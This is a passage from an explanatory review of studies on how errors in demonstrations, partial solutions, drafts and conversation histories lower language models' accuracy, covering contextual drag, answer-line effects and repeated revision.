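| Base-9 addition | 7.2% | 46.4% | 26.6% | 6.0% |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5% | 23.9% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Commands, same length as the examples | 8.8% | 32.7% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
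| Commands, longer than the examples | 0.0% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Family relations | 40.0% | 45.7% | 41.4% | 28.3% |

False steps did much more harm than irrelevant ones in the arithmetic and family-relations tasks, and about as much in the command tasks. In base-9 arithmetic, two false steps per rationale halved accuracy, to 23.2%. With six, the model did slightly worse than with no demonstrations.

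This is surprising, because the rest of each solution does not use the false lines. In the base-9 example, the stray line 13 + 8 = 21 comes straight after the first sum, 6 + 7 = 13. Suppose a model is then given 62 + 58. The right method starts with 2 + 8 = 10, so in base 9 it writes 1 and carries 1. Then 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so it writes 3 and carries 1, giving 131. A model that copies the stray line will write 10 + 8 = 18 after the first sum. If it continues from 18, it writes 0, carries 2 and ends up with 140. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy but no copying rate, so it is unclear how often GPT-3.5 made this kind of mistake.

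Adding demonstrations lowered accuracy when the prompts were most heavily corrupted. With clean base-9 rationales, accuracy rose from 24.8% with one demonstration to 50.5% with five. It still rose with two false steps in each rationale, from 17.5% to 25.6%, but with six false steps it fell from 11.3% to 5.7%. Irrelevant steps did not have this effect. In base 11, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 16.1% even in the prompts with the most irrelevant steps. The Bayesian account would predict this difference if each rationale full of false steps counts as further evidence for a strange procedure.

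With six false steps in each rationale, the model got most sums wrong even when it always chose the most probable next word. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks that word. When the researchers lowered it from 1 to 0, which removes the randomness, accuracy with clean rationales rose from 46.4% to 61.0%, but accuracy with the false steps stayed at about 5%.

Mixing up the demonstrations did much less damage. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the three base-9 rationales so that each accompanied the wrong question, accuracy fell only to 34.5%. Each rationale still showed how to add in base 9, which was apparently what the model needed.

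All of these scores come from models of 2023 and early 2024, and a current reasoning model might lose much less.

### Logical errors and slips

NoRa's false steps never changed an example's answer, but the errors models make when writing their own demonstrations sometimes do. Li, Wang and Li (2023) tested such demonstrations in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?* For each GSM8K question, they had GPT-3.5 write and solve five similar problems, then used these as demonstrations for the original question. Accuracy was 77.0%, almost the same as the 77.4% with demonstrations written by people.

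The researchers then checked by hand the demonstrations behind 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| Wrong demonstrations out of five | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 7 |
| All 5 | 3 | 6 |

All five demonstrations were correct for 65% of the model's right answers but only 10% of its wrong ones. When the model answered correctly despite faulty demonstrations, the faults were usually shallow, such as calculation slips, questions that lacked necessary information, or answers that the researchers' software had rounded to a whole number. Logical errors in the reasoning were rarer. In a wider check of 40 right answers, only two had sound reasoning after three or more logically flawed demonstrations.

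The experiment does not establish that logical errors cause wrong answers and slips do not. The samples are small, and a model that cannot do a certain kind of problem will probably write bad demonstrations of it and also fail the test question, even if the demonstrations have no influence. Still, errors in GSM8K demonstrations cannot have lowered accuracy much overall. If the proportions in the table hold for the whole test, nearly half of the prompts contained at least one wrong demonstration, and accuracy still matched the accuracy with human-written demonstrations.

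### Whether the model needs the method

The small drop in performance on GSM8K agrees with the studies in which invalid rationales kept most of the benefit of valid ones, but it conflicts with the NoRa results. One possible explanation, which none of these studies tested, is that errors do the most damage when the model has to learn the method from the prompt. GPT-3.5 had presumably seen many grade-school word problems in training, but it could hardly add in base 9 without demonstrations.

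NoRa's data allow a rough check. If the explanation is right, the models that gain most from clean demonstrations should lose most when the demonstrations contain false steps. In base 9, Google's Gemini Pro (January 2024) gained 75 points from clean demonstrations and lost 67 of them when each rationale contained four false steps. GPT-3.5 gained 39 points and lost 36. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 gained 3 and lost at most 2. These results fit the explanation but don't strongly support it, because a model can only lose the accuracy it has. Llama 2 scored 4.9% with clean demonstrations, so it could not have lost much under any explanation.

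The comparison between tasks gives less support to the idea that false steps do more harm when a model needs the examples to learn the method. On the commands task, GPT-3.5 gained 24 points from clean demonstrations but lost only 10 when they contained many false steps. On family relations, it gained 6 points from clean demonstrations and lost 17 to false steps. It could already answer 40% of the family questions without demonstrations, and false steps pulled it well below that level. Needing the method may make a model more vulnerable, but false steps can also harm a model that doesn't need it.

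The type of error could also explain part of the conflict between the results. The invalid rationales for GSM8K had no method in common, so a model had little to pick up from them. NoRa's arithmetic demonstrations repeatedly put the same type of stray sum in the same type of place. Researchers would have to test both repeated and unrelated errors on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks to separate the two explanations.

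Li and colleagues ran one small test on an unfamiliar task, 200 additions in base 5. GPT-3.5 scored 24.0% with its own worked demonstrations and 27.0% with human-written ones. This gap is wider than the one on GSM8K, but it is weak evidence because it amounts to six problems.

### Errors in partial solutions

An error in a partial solution concerns the problem the model has to finish. In March 2026, Aravindan and Kejriwal compared five ways of altering a solution's opening, using 100 GSM8K problems for each. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy 13 models lost compared with an unaltered opening, with separate averages for the five smallest models, which have between 3 and about 8 billion weights, and the other eight. The size of one of the five, GPT-4o-mini, is an outside estimate.

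| Alteration | All 13 models | Five smallest | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 18.0 | 40.6 | 3.9 |
| Changed units | 8.6 | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Skipped steps | 2.2 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Extra steps | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The five smallest models lost between 25 and 58 points from arithmetic errors, with Ministral 3B at the bottom, and none of the others lost more than 8, so the average loss of 18 points doesn't describe any of them well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the error than without it, a difference well within chance for 100 problems.

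For the larger models, arithmetic errors did no more damage than changed units. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points with arithmetic errors and 8 with changed units. The ranking from the overall average therefore mainly describes small models, which limits its use for deciding which errors to look for.

In one published case, an error in the altered solution spread to the model's answer. In the problem, Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times as many, and he then gives away half of the total. The altered solution stated that 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 to get 27 instead of the correct 28. In another case, the altered solution stated that 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash reworked the problem, used 33 and called the 89 a typo. Mistral Large, given the same error, wrote that it would review the partial solution for mistakes and reached the right answer without mentioning the 89.

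These cases show the range of responses, but they are not a fair comparison of the models. Subtracting 7 from 40 cannot give 89, and a reader is likely to notice the error. The difference between 54 and 56 is much easier to miss. Aravindan and Kejriwal chose the wrong results at random and did not report whether implausible results did less harm.

The changed units were not really errors. In one problem, a window cleaner needs 10 × 16 minutes, and the altered solution correctly gave the total as 9,600 seconds. The question asked for minutes, so GPT-4o-mini's answer of 9,600 was wrong. But many GSM8K questions do not name a unit, as Aravindan and Kejriwal point out, so the scoring may have counted some correct quantities as wrong.

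Each false claim was added as a line such as "The problem author thinks 3/4*4000 = -8528", with the correct equation left in place. Llama 3.1 8B lost 17 points, and no other model lost more than 7. Ministral 8B did not adopt a claim that 40 + 5 = 4, but it then reinterpreted a daily increase of 5 squats as an increase that itself grew by 5 every day, and answered 60 instead of 45. Many of the false claims were absurd, such as a negative number of gallons, so the small average loss is weak evidence of how models would handle a plausible mistake attributed to an authority.

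Seemingly harmless extra steps gave away the answer in at least one published example. The question asks for Rachel's age, which is 19, and the added text says she turned 19 this year and that 19 is her favourite number. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that even random, irrelevant documents in the prompt could sharply reduce the accuracy of strong reasoning models. Those documents were not steps in a worked solution, but the result is a reason not to assume that large models can ignore unneeded text.

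Aravindan and Kejriwal also estimated how robustness grows with model size. For every tenfold increase in the number of weights, the ratio of accuracy with the alteration to accuracy without it rose by 0.194 for arithmetic errors, by 0.065 for changed units and by about 0.03 for false claims and skipped steps. They had to guess the sizes of the Claude, Gemini and larger GPT models (500 billion to 2 trillion weights), so these figures are useful mainly for their ordering.

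### Harder problems, more copied errors

GSM8K is easy for current models, which can often solve its problems again from scratch. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) also tested partial solutions to harder problems. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps, altered one step in each solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

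For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer rose steeply as the benchmarks got harder. It was 3.9% on GSM8K, where the model normally solves 86.5% of problems. It was 22.3% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, where normal accuracy was 74.8%. On BIG-Bench Hard, where normal accuracy was 57.9%, it was 40.9%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trend. The trend was weaker for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had reasoning training and passed on fewer errors.

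This is the closest existing test of the idea that errors do the most damage where the model depends on the text, although it used partial solutions rather than worked examples. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B reached the right answer in 94.5% of cases without any comment on the altered step, so it evidently did not depend on that step.

However, some of the wrong answers on hard tasks may have had nothing to do with the alteration, because a model that solves 58% of the problems in a set can easily fail one that it solved the first time. Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers repeated more of the altered text than those in which the model ignored the alteration, so at least some of the errors did spread. But when human annotators checked one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases that an automatic rule had classed as spreading errors, they judged that the model had ignored the altered step in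 40% of them.

The type of error seems to matter more than Jia and Mu conclude. They hold that difficulty matters far more, since the task accounts for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical analysis explains, and the type of error for 0.8%. But on the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, changing numbers led to wrong answers about three times as often as altering the wording, for example by reversing a conclusion. With changed numbers, 64.5% of continuations ended in a wrong answer, compared with between 18.6% and 24.2% with altered wording.

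The two studies' results also differ widely. In Jia and Mu's tests on GSM8K, changed numbers almost never misled Gemma-2-9B, while in Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests, wrong results lowered Gemma 3 4B's score by 56 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 35. Model size alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. One possible reason is that Jia and Mu could change any number in a step, which might leave the step's result correct, whereas Aravindan and Kejriwal always falsified the result.

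### Wrong steps or a wrong answer line

Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the end of a solution usually corrupts the answer too. If accuracy then falls, the model may have followed the bad reasoning or only repeated the number in the last line.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models a question along with a complete solution and asked for the answer. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, answered 97% of GSM8K questions correctly when the solution was uncorrupted. Corrupting the first or middle third of the solution made no difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21%.

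Garcia then deleted the answer line and kept all of the reasoning. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a loss of 4 points instead of 76. The smaller loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 points, but even 7 would be a tenfold reduction. Errors in the middle of the solution now did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 6 points.

A second experiment combined right and wrong steps with right and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer.

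| Steps | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

When the answer line was right, wrong steps lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, which is Garcia's main evidence that models follow the answer line and not the steps. But in the lower half of the table, where the answer line was wrong, right steps raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40%, so it did make some use of them.

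Garcia also tested more models on solutions with correct steps and a wrong final line.

| Model | Followed the wrong line | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

The effect had almost vanished in the largest model, but it declines less smoothly than the table suggests, because Garcia did not use the same prompt for every row. The 100% for Qwen2.5-7B comes from a strongly worded final line and includes answers in which the model added a minus sign to the wrong number. Without those answers the figure is 30%, though the model gave no right answers by either count. With a plainer final line, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time, Qwen2.5-14B 6% and Qwen2.5-32B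 1%. Size is not the only influence, as Qwen3-14B, from a newer series, still followed the wrong line in nearly half of all cases. Garcia tested no model with more than 32 billion weights.

The distilled DeepSeek model still followed wrong lines despite its training on long reasoning. Training models to follow instructions did not cause this either, since a version of Qwen2.5-7B without that training followed the plainer wrong line even more often, in 90% of cases.

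The wrong answer had this effect only when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time when it was at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question. Who had written the steps made little difference. Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong line placed after its own reasoning in 69% of cases, about as often as after a supplied solution.

These figures come from tests in which the model read an answer off a finished solution, a task that is easier to disrupt than solving a problem. Qwen2.5-3B solved 49% of one set of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its own steps, but when Garcia gave it only the question, it was right at most 12% of the time, so it was evidently answering almost immediately in those tests. A model with room to rework the problem might detect that the last line contradicts the steps.

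Jia and Mu's results give some support to this. One of their five alterations to the wording asserted a wrong answer with great confidence, immediately before the point where Gemma-2-9B had to continue. On MMLU, all five led to wrong answers at similar rates, around 22%. Stating a wrong answer apparently did no more damage than other errors when the model still had reasoning to write.

### Early and late errors

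Several studies have found that errors near the end of a solution do the most damage, and a likely reason is that the end includes the line that states the answer. Garcia repeated the method of a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and others, using GSM8K and Qwen2.5-3B. The last steps appeared to matter most when the answer lines were included, but no part of the solution stood out strongly without them.

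Errors early in a worked example can do more damage than errors near the end. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose solutions set out the key quantities at the start and did not state the answer at the end. Phi-3-mini solved 80% of them with a correct solution in the prompt, 70% when the last third of the solution was corrupt, and only 3% when the first third was. The later steps referred back to the quantities from the beginning and were of little use without the right ones.

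*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) reports that late errors also did more harm than early ones in medical reasoning, though it measured how evaluators rated the reasoning, not whether a model that read it got the right answer. The paper suggests, as one explanation, that a corrupt conclusion discredits everything before it, which is close to Garcia's point about answer lines. Replacing steps with reasoning from another question, or adding irrelevant steps, lowered the paper's measure of overall value by 27 to 51%.

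Errors that models make by themselves tend to start early. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that when a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion weights made a mistake on competition mathematics, the mistake often came near the beginning and the later steps were consistent with it. The error in such a solution carries through the steps to the answer line, so a reader who trusts either the steps or that line will get the wrong answer. A planted error that contradicts the rest of the solution is probably an easier case.

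### Garcia's controls and the earlier results

Garcia recommends three controls for corruption studies. Researchers should test the model on the question alone, because a model that can answer without the solution will seem immune to errors in it. They should record where the solution states its answer and repeat the test with that line removed. They should also corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which examines models that grade solutions, cites Garcia's finding as a reason to corrupt reasoning and answers separately. One alteration changes the final answer everywhere it appears, so the solution consistently supports the wrong number.

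NoRa meets most of these standards. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy without demonstrations, and every answer in their demonstrations was correct, so the false steps must have caused the losses. A model could not solve the test question by repeating one of those answers, because they belonged to other problems. The studies of invalid rationales also kept their answers correct, so the answers do not explain why their results differ from NoRa's. However, Zhou and colleagues scattered the false steps throughout the rationales, so their results do not show how an error's position affects accuracy.

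The self-written demonstrations are harder to interpret because either the reasoning or the answer could have misled the model. Li and colleagues found that wrong reasoning and a wrong answer almost always occurred together. Sound reasoning came with a mismatched answer in only two of the 40 prompts they checked.

Aravindan and Kejriwal compared altered openings with unaltered ones but not with the question alone. The larger models may therefore have withstood the errors by ignoring the opening. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated parts of the money problem even when the opening was correct.

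Some of their openings were also nearly complete solutions. In the window problem, the altered line contained the final result, so the model only had to repeat it. In another problem, the solution already included the calculation that Roger had 14 − 12 = 2 more pieces of candy. In the next line, the author was said to think that 14 − 12 = 4, and Ministral 3B answered 4. The model may have deferred to the author, or it may have repeated the last number it read. Putting the same false equation at the end without mentioning an author would distinguish between these explanations.

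## Wrong attempts at the same problem

Unlike a partial solution, which commits the model to somebody else's opening, a draft leaves it free to start again, at least in principle. People often give models drafts to improve, hoping that seeing a failed attempt will help. A programmer pastes in code that failed its tests and asks for a working version, and many automated systems send a model's own answer back to it for revision. Cheng and colleagues found in *Contextual Drag* (March 2026) that models usually do worse after seeing a failed attempt. They use the term "contextual drag" for the way a wrong draft pulls the next attempt towards errors of similar structure.

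### One or two wrong drafts

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks. Four were competition mathematics, using problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT (the Harvard-MIT tournament). The others were science questions (GPQA Diamond), general-knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux), reasoning about code (CRUXEval-I) and the Game of 24. Because of the cost, the researchers ran the three commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, only on the mathematics.

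For each task, they had eight open models solve every problem without a draft and picked the three best models. They kept only the problems on which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers, and used the wrong answers as drafts. The drafts therefore contain errors that strong models really make, unlike planted errors such as 40 − 7 = 89.

The prompt contained one or two wrong drafts, with instructions to check each draft step by step, stop at the first fatal mistake, judge the draft "correct" or "incorrect", and then write a complete solution, which could reuse sound ideas from the draft. Each model answered every problem 16 times. These rows show the range of results.

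| Model and task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Nemotron-32B, MMLU-Redux | 67.3% | 32.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, CRUXEval-I | 89.2% | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, HMMT 2025 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, HMMT 2025 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2024 | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |

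GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of two open models from OpenAI, lost two-thirds of its accuracy on AIME 2024. Most of the open models lost between 10 and 20 points on mathematics. A second wrong draft lowered accuracy much further on MMLU-Redux and the Game of 24, but sometimes made little difference on mathematics.

The commercial models lost much less accuracy, at most about 6 points after one wrong draft. GPT-5's drop on HMMT 2025 amounts to 21 more wrong answers out of 336. Gemini 3 Pro got 334 of the 336 right with or without the draft. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on AIME 2025 are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in all three conditions, which could be a coincidence or an error in the paper's table, so small differences between the two models should be treated with caution.

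Two of the smallest models improved slightly on HMMT 2024. Qwen3-8B solved only about a fifth of those problems without help, and the drafts came from stronger models. A weak model has little accuracy to lose on these problems, and it may benefit from the correct parts of a wrong draft.

### The choice of problems and the instruction to check

These losses were measured on problems of intermediate difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B solves 72.7% of all 30 AIME 2024 problems but only 51.9% of the ten that Cheng and colleagues selected. If wrong drafts had no effect on the other 20, the model's loss over the whole competition would be about 11 points instead of 34. The selection makes sense because revision can help most on problems that a model sometimes gets wrong, but it makes the losses larger than a user would see on a typical mixture of problems. With only ten problems, a couple of unusually misleading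 drafts could also change the result.

The instruction to check the draft matters more. The researchers ran a version of the prompt without it and also tested correct drafts. Here are the results for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Competition | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check | Wrong draft, not told to check | Right draft, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 73.1% |
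| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 46.6% | 73.6% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 30.1% | 70.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 42.3% | 76.8% |

Dropping the instruction to check the draft first cut the average loss from 33 points to 11. About two-thirds of this model's often-quoted drop in mathematics therefore depends on that instruction, though one would expect checking to help. Cheng and colleagues point out that checking makes the model's output longer, which may hurt its reasoning, but they did not test that explanation separately.

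The instruction to check the draft does not explain contextual drag in general, because a wrong draft does harm with or without it. In the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B did about equally badly with the instruction (41.6%) and without it (39.8%). On the science questions, Qwen3-32B fell from 57.6% to 34.2% when told to check the draft, and to 22.7% when not told. Whether the instruction reduces or increases the harm depends on the model and the task.

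Changing the prompt's layout also had mixed effects. Moving the question to the start of the prompt, before the instructions, and the draft to the middle raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 48.5% to 53.6% but lowered its accuracy on the code questions from 81.0% to 55.5%.

A good control is harder to find for drafts than for demonstrations. A flawed demonstration can be compared with a correct one of the same length and subject, but a correct draft gives away the answer. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B gained 21 points from a correct draft and lost 34 from a wrong one. The 56-point gap between the two combines the harm of the error with the benefit of being given the answer. The main results don't include a draft of equal length for an unrelated problem, which would show how much of the damage comes from simply having a long text in the prompt.

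The researchers also tried up to four drafts at once, in every mixture of right and wrong. When all the drafts were wrong, accuracy fell further as their number grew. Adding right drafts generally helped a lot, but GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-32B still struggled on the code and science questions when most of the drafts were wrong.

### Comparing solutions as trees

The Game of 24 helps separate copying from confusion, because the researchers could compare solutions as trees. The four given numbers are the leaves, and each operation is a node that joins two branches. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of nodes one has to add, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other.

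In an invented example with the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 8, the wrong draft is (8 × 3) + (4 − 2), which equals 26. Two models then try again.

| Part of the tree | Wrong draft | First new attempt | Second new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | + | + | × |
| Left branch | 8 × 3 | 8 × 3 | 8 − 4 |
| Right branch | 4 − 2 | 4 ÷ 2 | 3 × 2 |
| Result | 26 | 26 | 24 |
| Changes from the draft | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The first new attempt replaces a minus sign with a division sign and keeps everything else. The second changes the labels of all three operations and of two leaves, the 3 and the 4. The first model's attempt is still based on making 24 from 8 × 3 and eliminating the other numbers, while the second model's uses a different method.

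On average, models' solutions were closer to a wrong draft when that draft was in the prompt than when it wasn't. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with two drafts, measuring the distance to the nearer one. The gap remained when the researchers removed the prompt's permission to reuse sound ideas, so that permission alone doesn't explain it.

A solution can be close to a wrong draft and still be right. With the numbers 3, 4, 4 and 8, the draft (8 × 3) + (4 ÷ 4) makes 25, and changing the division sign to a minus sign gives the right answer, 24. GPT-OSS-20B also solved 78% of the puzzles without a draft and only 42% with one. Only a wrong solution can be identical to a wrong draft, so the smaller average distance may partly reflect the larger number of wrong answers. Comparing only wrong solutions with each other would settle this. Even so, the tree test is better evidence of copying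 than accuracy alone, and it fits the idea that models reuse a draft's structure as well as its final answer.

### Repeated revision

If one wrong draft makes the next attempt worse, errors could build up when a model revises its work repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B. The model first solved each problem from the question alone. In each later round, it tried again with its previous answer, right or wrong, as a draft. Averaged over 16 runs, accuracy gradually declined. When the model instead produced many independent solutions and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily.

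Majority voting has an advantage over revision because it combines many attempts, while revision ends with one. Comparing the revised answers with the model's own first attempt is more informative. The later rounds made the results worse, so the model would have done better to stop after the first.

A simple formula shows how this can happen even though right drafts help. Let p be the share of problems with a right answer in the current round. If c is the model's accuracy after a right draft and b its accuracy after a wrong one, then

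p(next) = c × p + b × (1 − p)

The first term counts right answers that survive revision, and the second counts wrong answers that revision repairs. After enough rounds, the two processes balance and p settles at

b / (1 − c + b)

On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B had a clean-slate accuracy of 51.9% and corrected 17.5% of its wrong drafts (b = 0.175). With these values, repeated revision settles below clean-slate accuracy if the model keeps less than about 84% of its right answers in each round (c < 0.84). It kept only 73.1%. The formula then gives a predicted accuracy of 46.4% after one revision, 43.3% after two and 41.6% after three, and it levels off at about 39%.

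This illustration treats all problems as equally hard. In practice, a model's right drafts are mostly on easier problems, where it is also more likely to stay right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the problems are easy (c = 0.95, b = 0.30) and half are hard (c = 0.51, b = 0.05). The averages are still about 0.73 and 0.175, but accuracy settles at 86% on the easy problems and 9% on the hard ones, or about 47% overall. That is still below the accuracy of a fresh start, but by much less.

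The prediction also depends on the prompt, so a few lines of instructions might determine whether the same model improves or deteriorates over repeated rounds. Without the instruction to check, b was 0.413, and the value of c needed to match a fresh start drops to about 0.62. Nobody measured c for that prompt, but if it stayed at 0.73, accuracy would rise to about 60% instead of falling to 39%.

### Revising or starting again

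*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared revising a failed attempt with starting over, using small programming models and 378 short coding tasks. When a model's first program failed, the model got up to eight more tries. In one condition, the prompt for each retry contained only the original question. In another, it also contained the failed program and a notice that the program was wrong.

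The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model, with 1.5 billion parameters, eventually solved 74.9% of the tasks when it started fresh on each attempt and 68.8% when it saw its failed program. The solve rate of the 3-billion-parameter model dropped from 77.8% to 70.9%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was under 2 points and could easily be due to chance.

The models that saw their own code mostly edited it. Between 33% and 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2% to 14% when they could not see it. This happened even though the prompt stated that the program was wrong. Adding the test results made no measurable difference.

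Verma then repeated the test on DeepSeek-Coder models and found that the penalty depended on how good a model's first attempts were. A model that solved 20% of the tasks at first lost 13.8 points when it saw its earlier attempts, and one that solved 71% lost 1.9. Weak and strong models stuck to their earlier programs about equally, but a strong model's failed program is a better starting point. This may also be why the commercial models in *Contextual Drag* lost so little, although Verma had only six data points and no large models.

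When the prompt instead contained two solved programs for other tasks as demonstrations, accuracy changed by at most about 3.5 points in either direction. Both experiments added a similar amount of code to the prompt, so length alone can't explain why the failed attempts did harm. But the solved programs differed from the failed attempts in correctness as well as in task, so the comparison doesn't show what effect an incorrect program for another task would have had.

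Larger models can benefit from revising their answers, but starting again can work better. *InteractBench* (2026) used competitive programming problems in which a program must send queries to find hidden information. Several rounds of revision with feedback improved the stronger models' results over a single attempt, but five independent attempts solved more problems than five rounds of revision.

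*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) provides the best evidence in favour of revision. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept solving more programming problems over successive rounds in which they received the results of running their code. Two models without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, mostly stopped improving after one or two rounds. The scores are cumulative. A problem counts as solved once any round has solved it, so a score can never fall and would not show a decline like GPT-OSS-20B's. Cumulative scoring is often right for programming, because a model can stop revising as soon as its code passes the tests. A student model answering AIME questions has no such signal and may well revise a right answer into a wrong one.

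A theoretical paper, *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), suggests that revision is useful when the model can find the first wrong step in a failed attempt. Knowing only that the whole solution is wrong rules out very little. Suppose a problem takes ten steps with three options at each, which gives 59,049 possible solutions. Ruling out one failed attempt leaves 59,048. If the model can tell that the first wrong step was the fourth, it can keep the first three steps and rule out one option for the fourth, which leaves 1,458. The paper's analysis requires the model to find the first wrong step with some reasonable probability after it has met the same failure several times. A model that rejects a draft without finding that step gets almost none of this benefit, and the draft is still in its prompt.

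### Errors over a long task

In a long task, a model's earlier mistakes stay in its prompt, although nobody presents them as drafts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple but long task. The prompt gives the model a dictionary that assigns each word a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user supplies a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

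Some decline over such a task is unavoidable. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ, so at 99% per step it has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. This assumes that p stays constant, but in the experiment it fell. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of about 95% per step.

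To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the models' histories with totals that were all correct, or wrong to a chosen extent, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The scoring penalised only new mistakes, not inherited ones. If the history gives 40 where the true total is 37, and the next word is worth 12, then 52 counts as right.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Very large models without thinking, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns if the history was correct, so the length of the prompt alone no longer reduced their accuracy much. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. Asking models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect either.

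Self-conditioning resembles contextual drag, but the model has less to copy, because a list of wrong totals contains no faulty method and an old total would rarely be a plausible answer to the next sum. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-filled history with more errors. Under the Bayesian account, the history is evidence of a careless writer. A model imitating that writer would make new mistakes of all kinds, whereas the trees in the Game of 24 suggest mistakes with a similar structure.

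Models do copy a wrong answer when it is repeated. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations as suggestions from the user or as earlier replies from the model, with no sign that they were wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on spatial mathematics problems and 40% worse on coding. In small open models, performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. The researchers often used a model's own most common mistake, which it might have made anyway. But randomly chosen wrong answers also lowered performance, so the effect does not depend on the model already being prone to the error.

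### Whether thinking removes the effect

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This seems to contradict *Contextual Drag*, in which every model was a reasoning model and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, lost 24 points on AIME 2024 after one wrong draft.

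Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. The models also worked on each turn from scratch, because the software removes the thinking from earlier turns and leaves only the answers. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to those answers.

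The second explanation can reconcile the studies. In the running-total task, a model can ignore its old answers and still have the dictionary and all the words it needs. The prompts in *Contextual Drag* tell the model to read the draft line by line, so a good part of its reasoning is about the wrong solution before it starts its own. The drafts also contain worked steps that a model can reuse, whereas the histories contain only totals. Finally, these models can easily look up a number and add it, but they solve the selected competition problems only about half the time.

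If this is right, thinking protects a model when it leads the model away from the error, not simply because the model thinks more. Two other results, both from Sinha and colleagues, fit this explanation. Models without thinking improved when they saw only the most recent turns. But the Qwen3 thinking models hardly gained from being told to re-check the running total in each turn, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. None of this evidence tests the explanation directly. A researcher could do that by giving the same thinking model a wrong draft with and without the draft's steps, and with and without an instruction to examine it.

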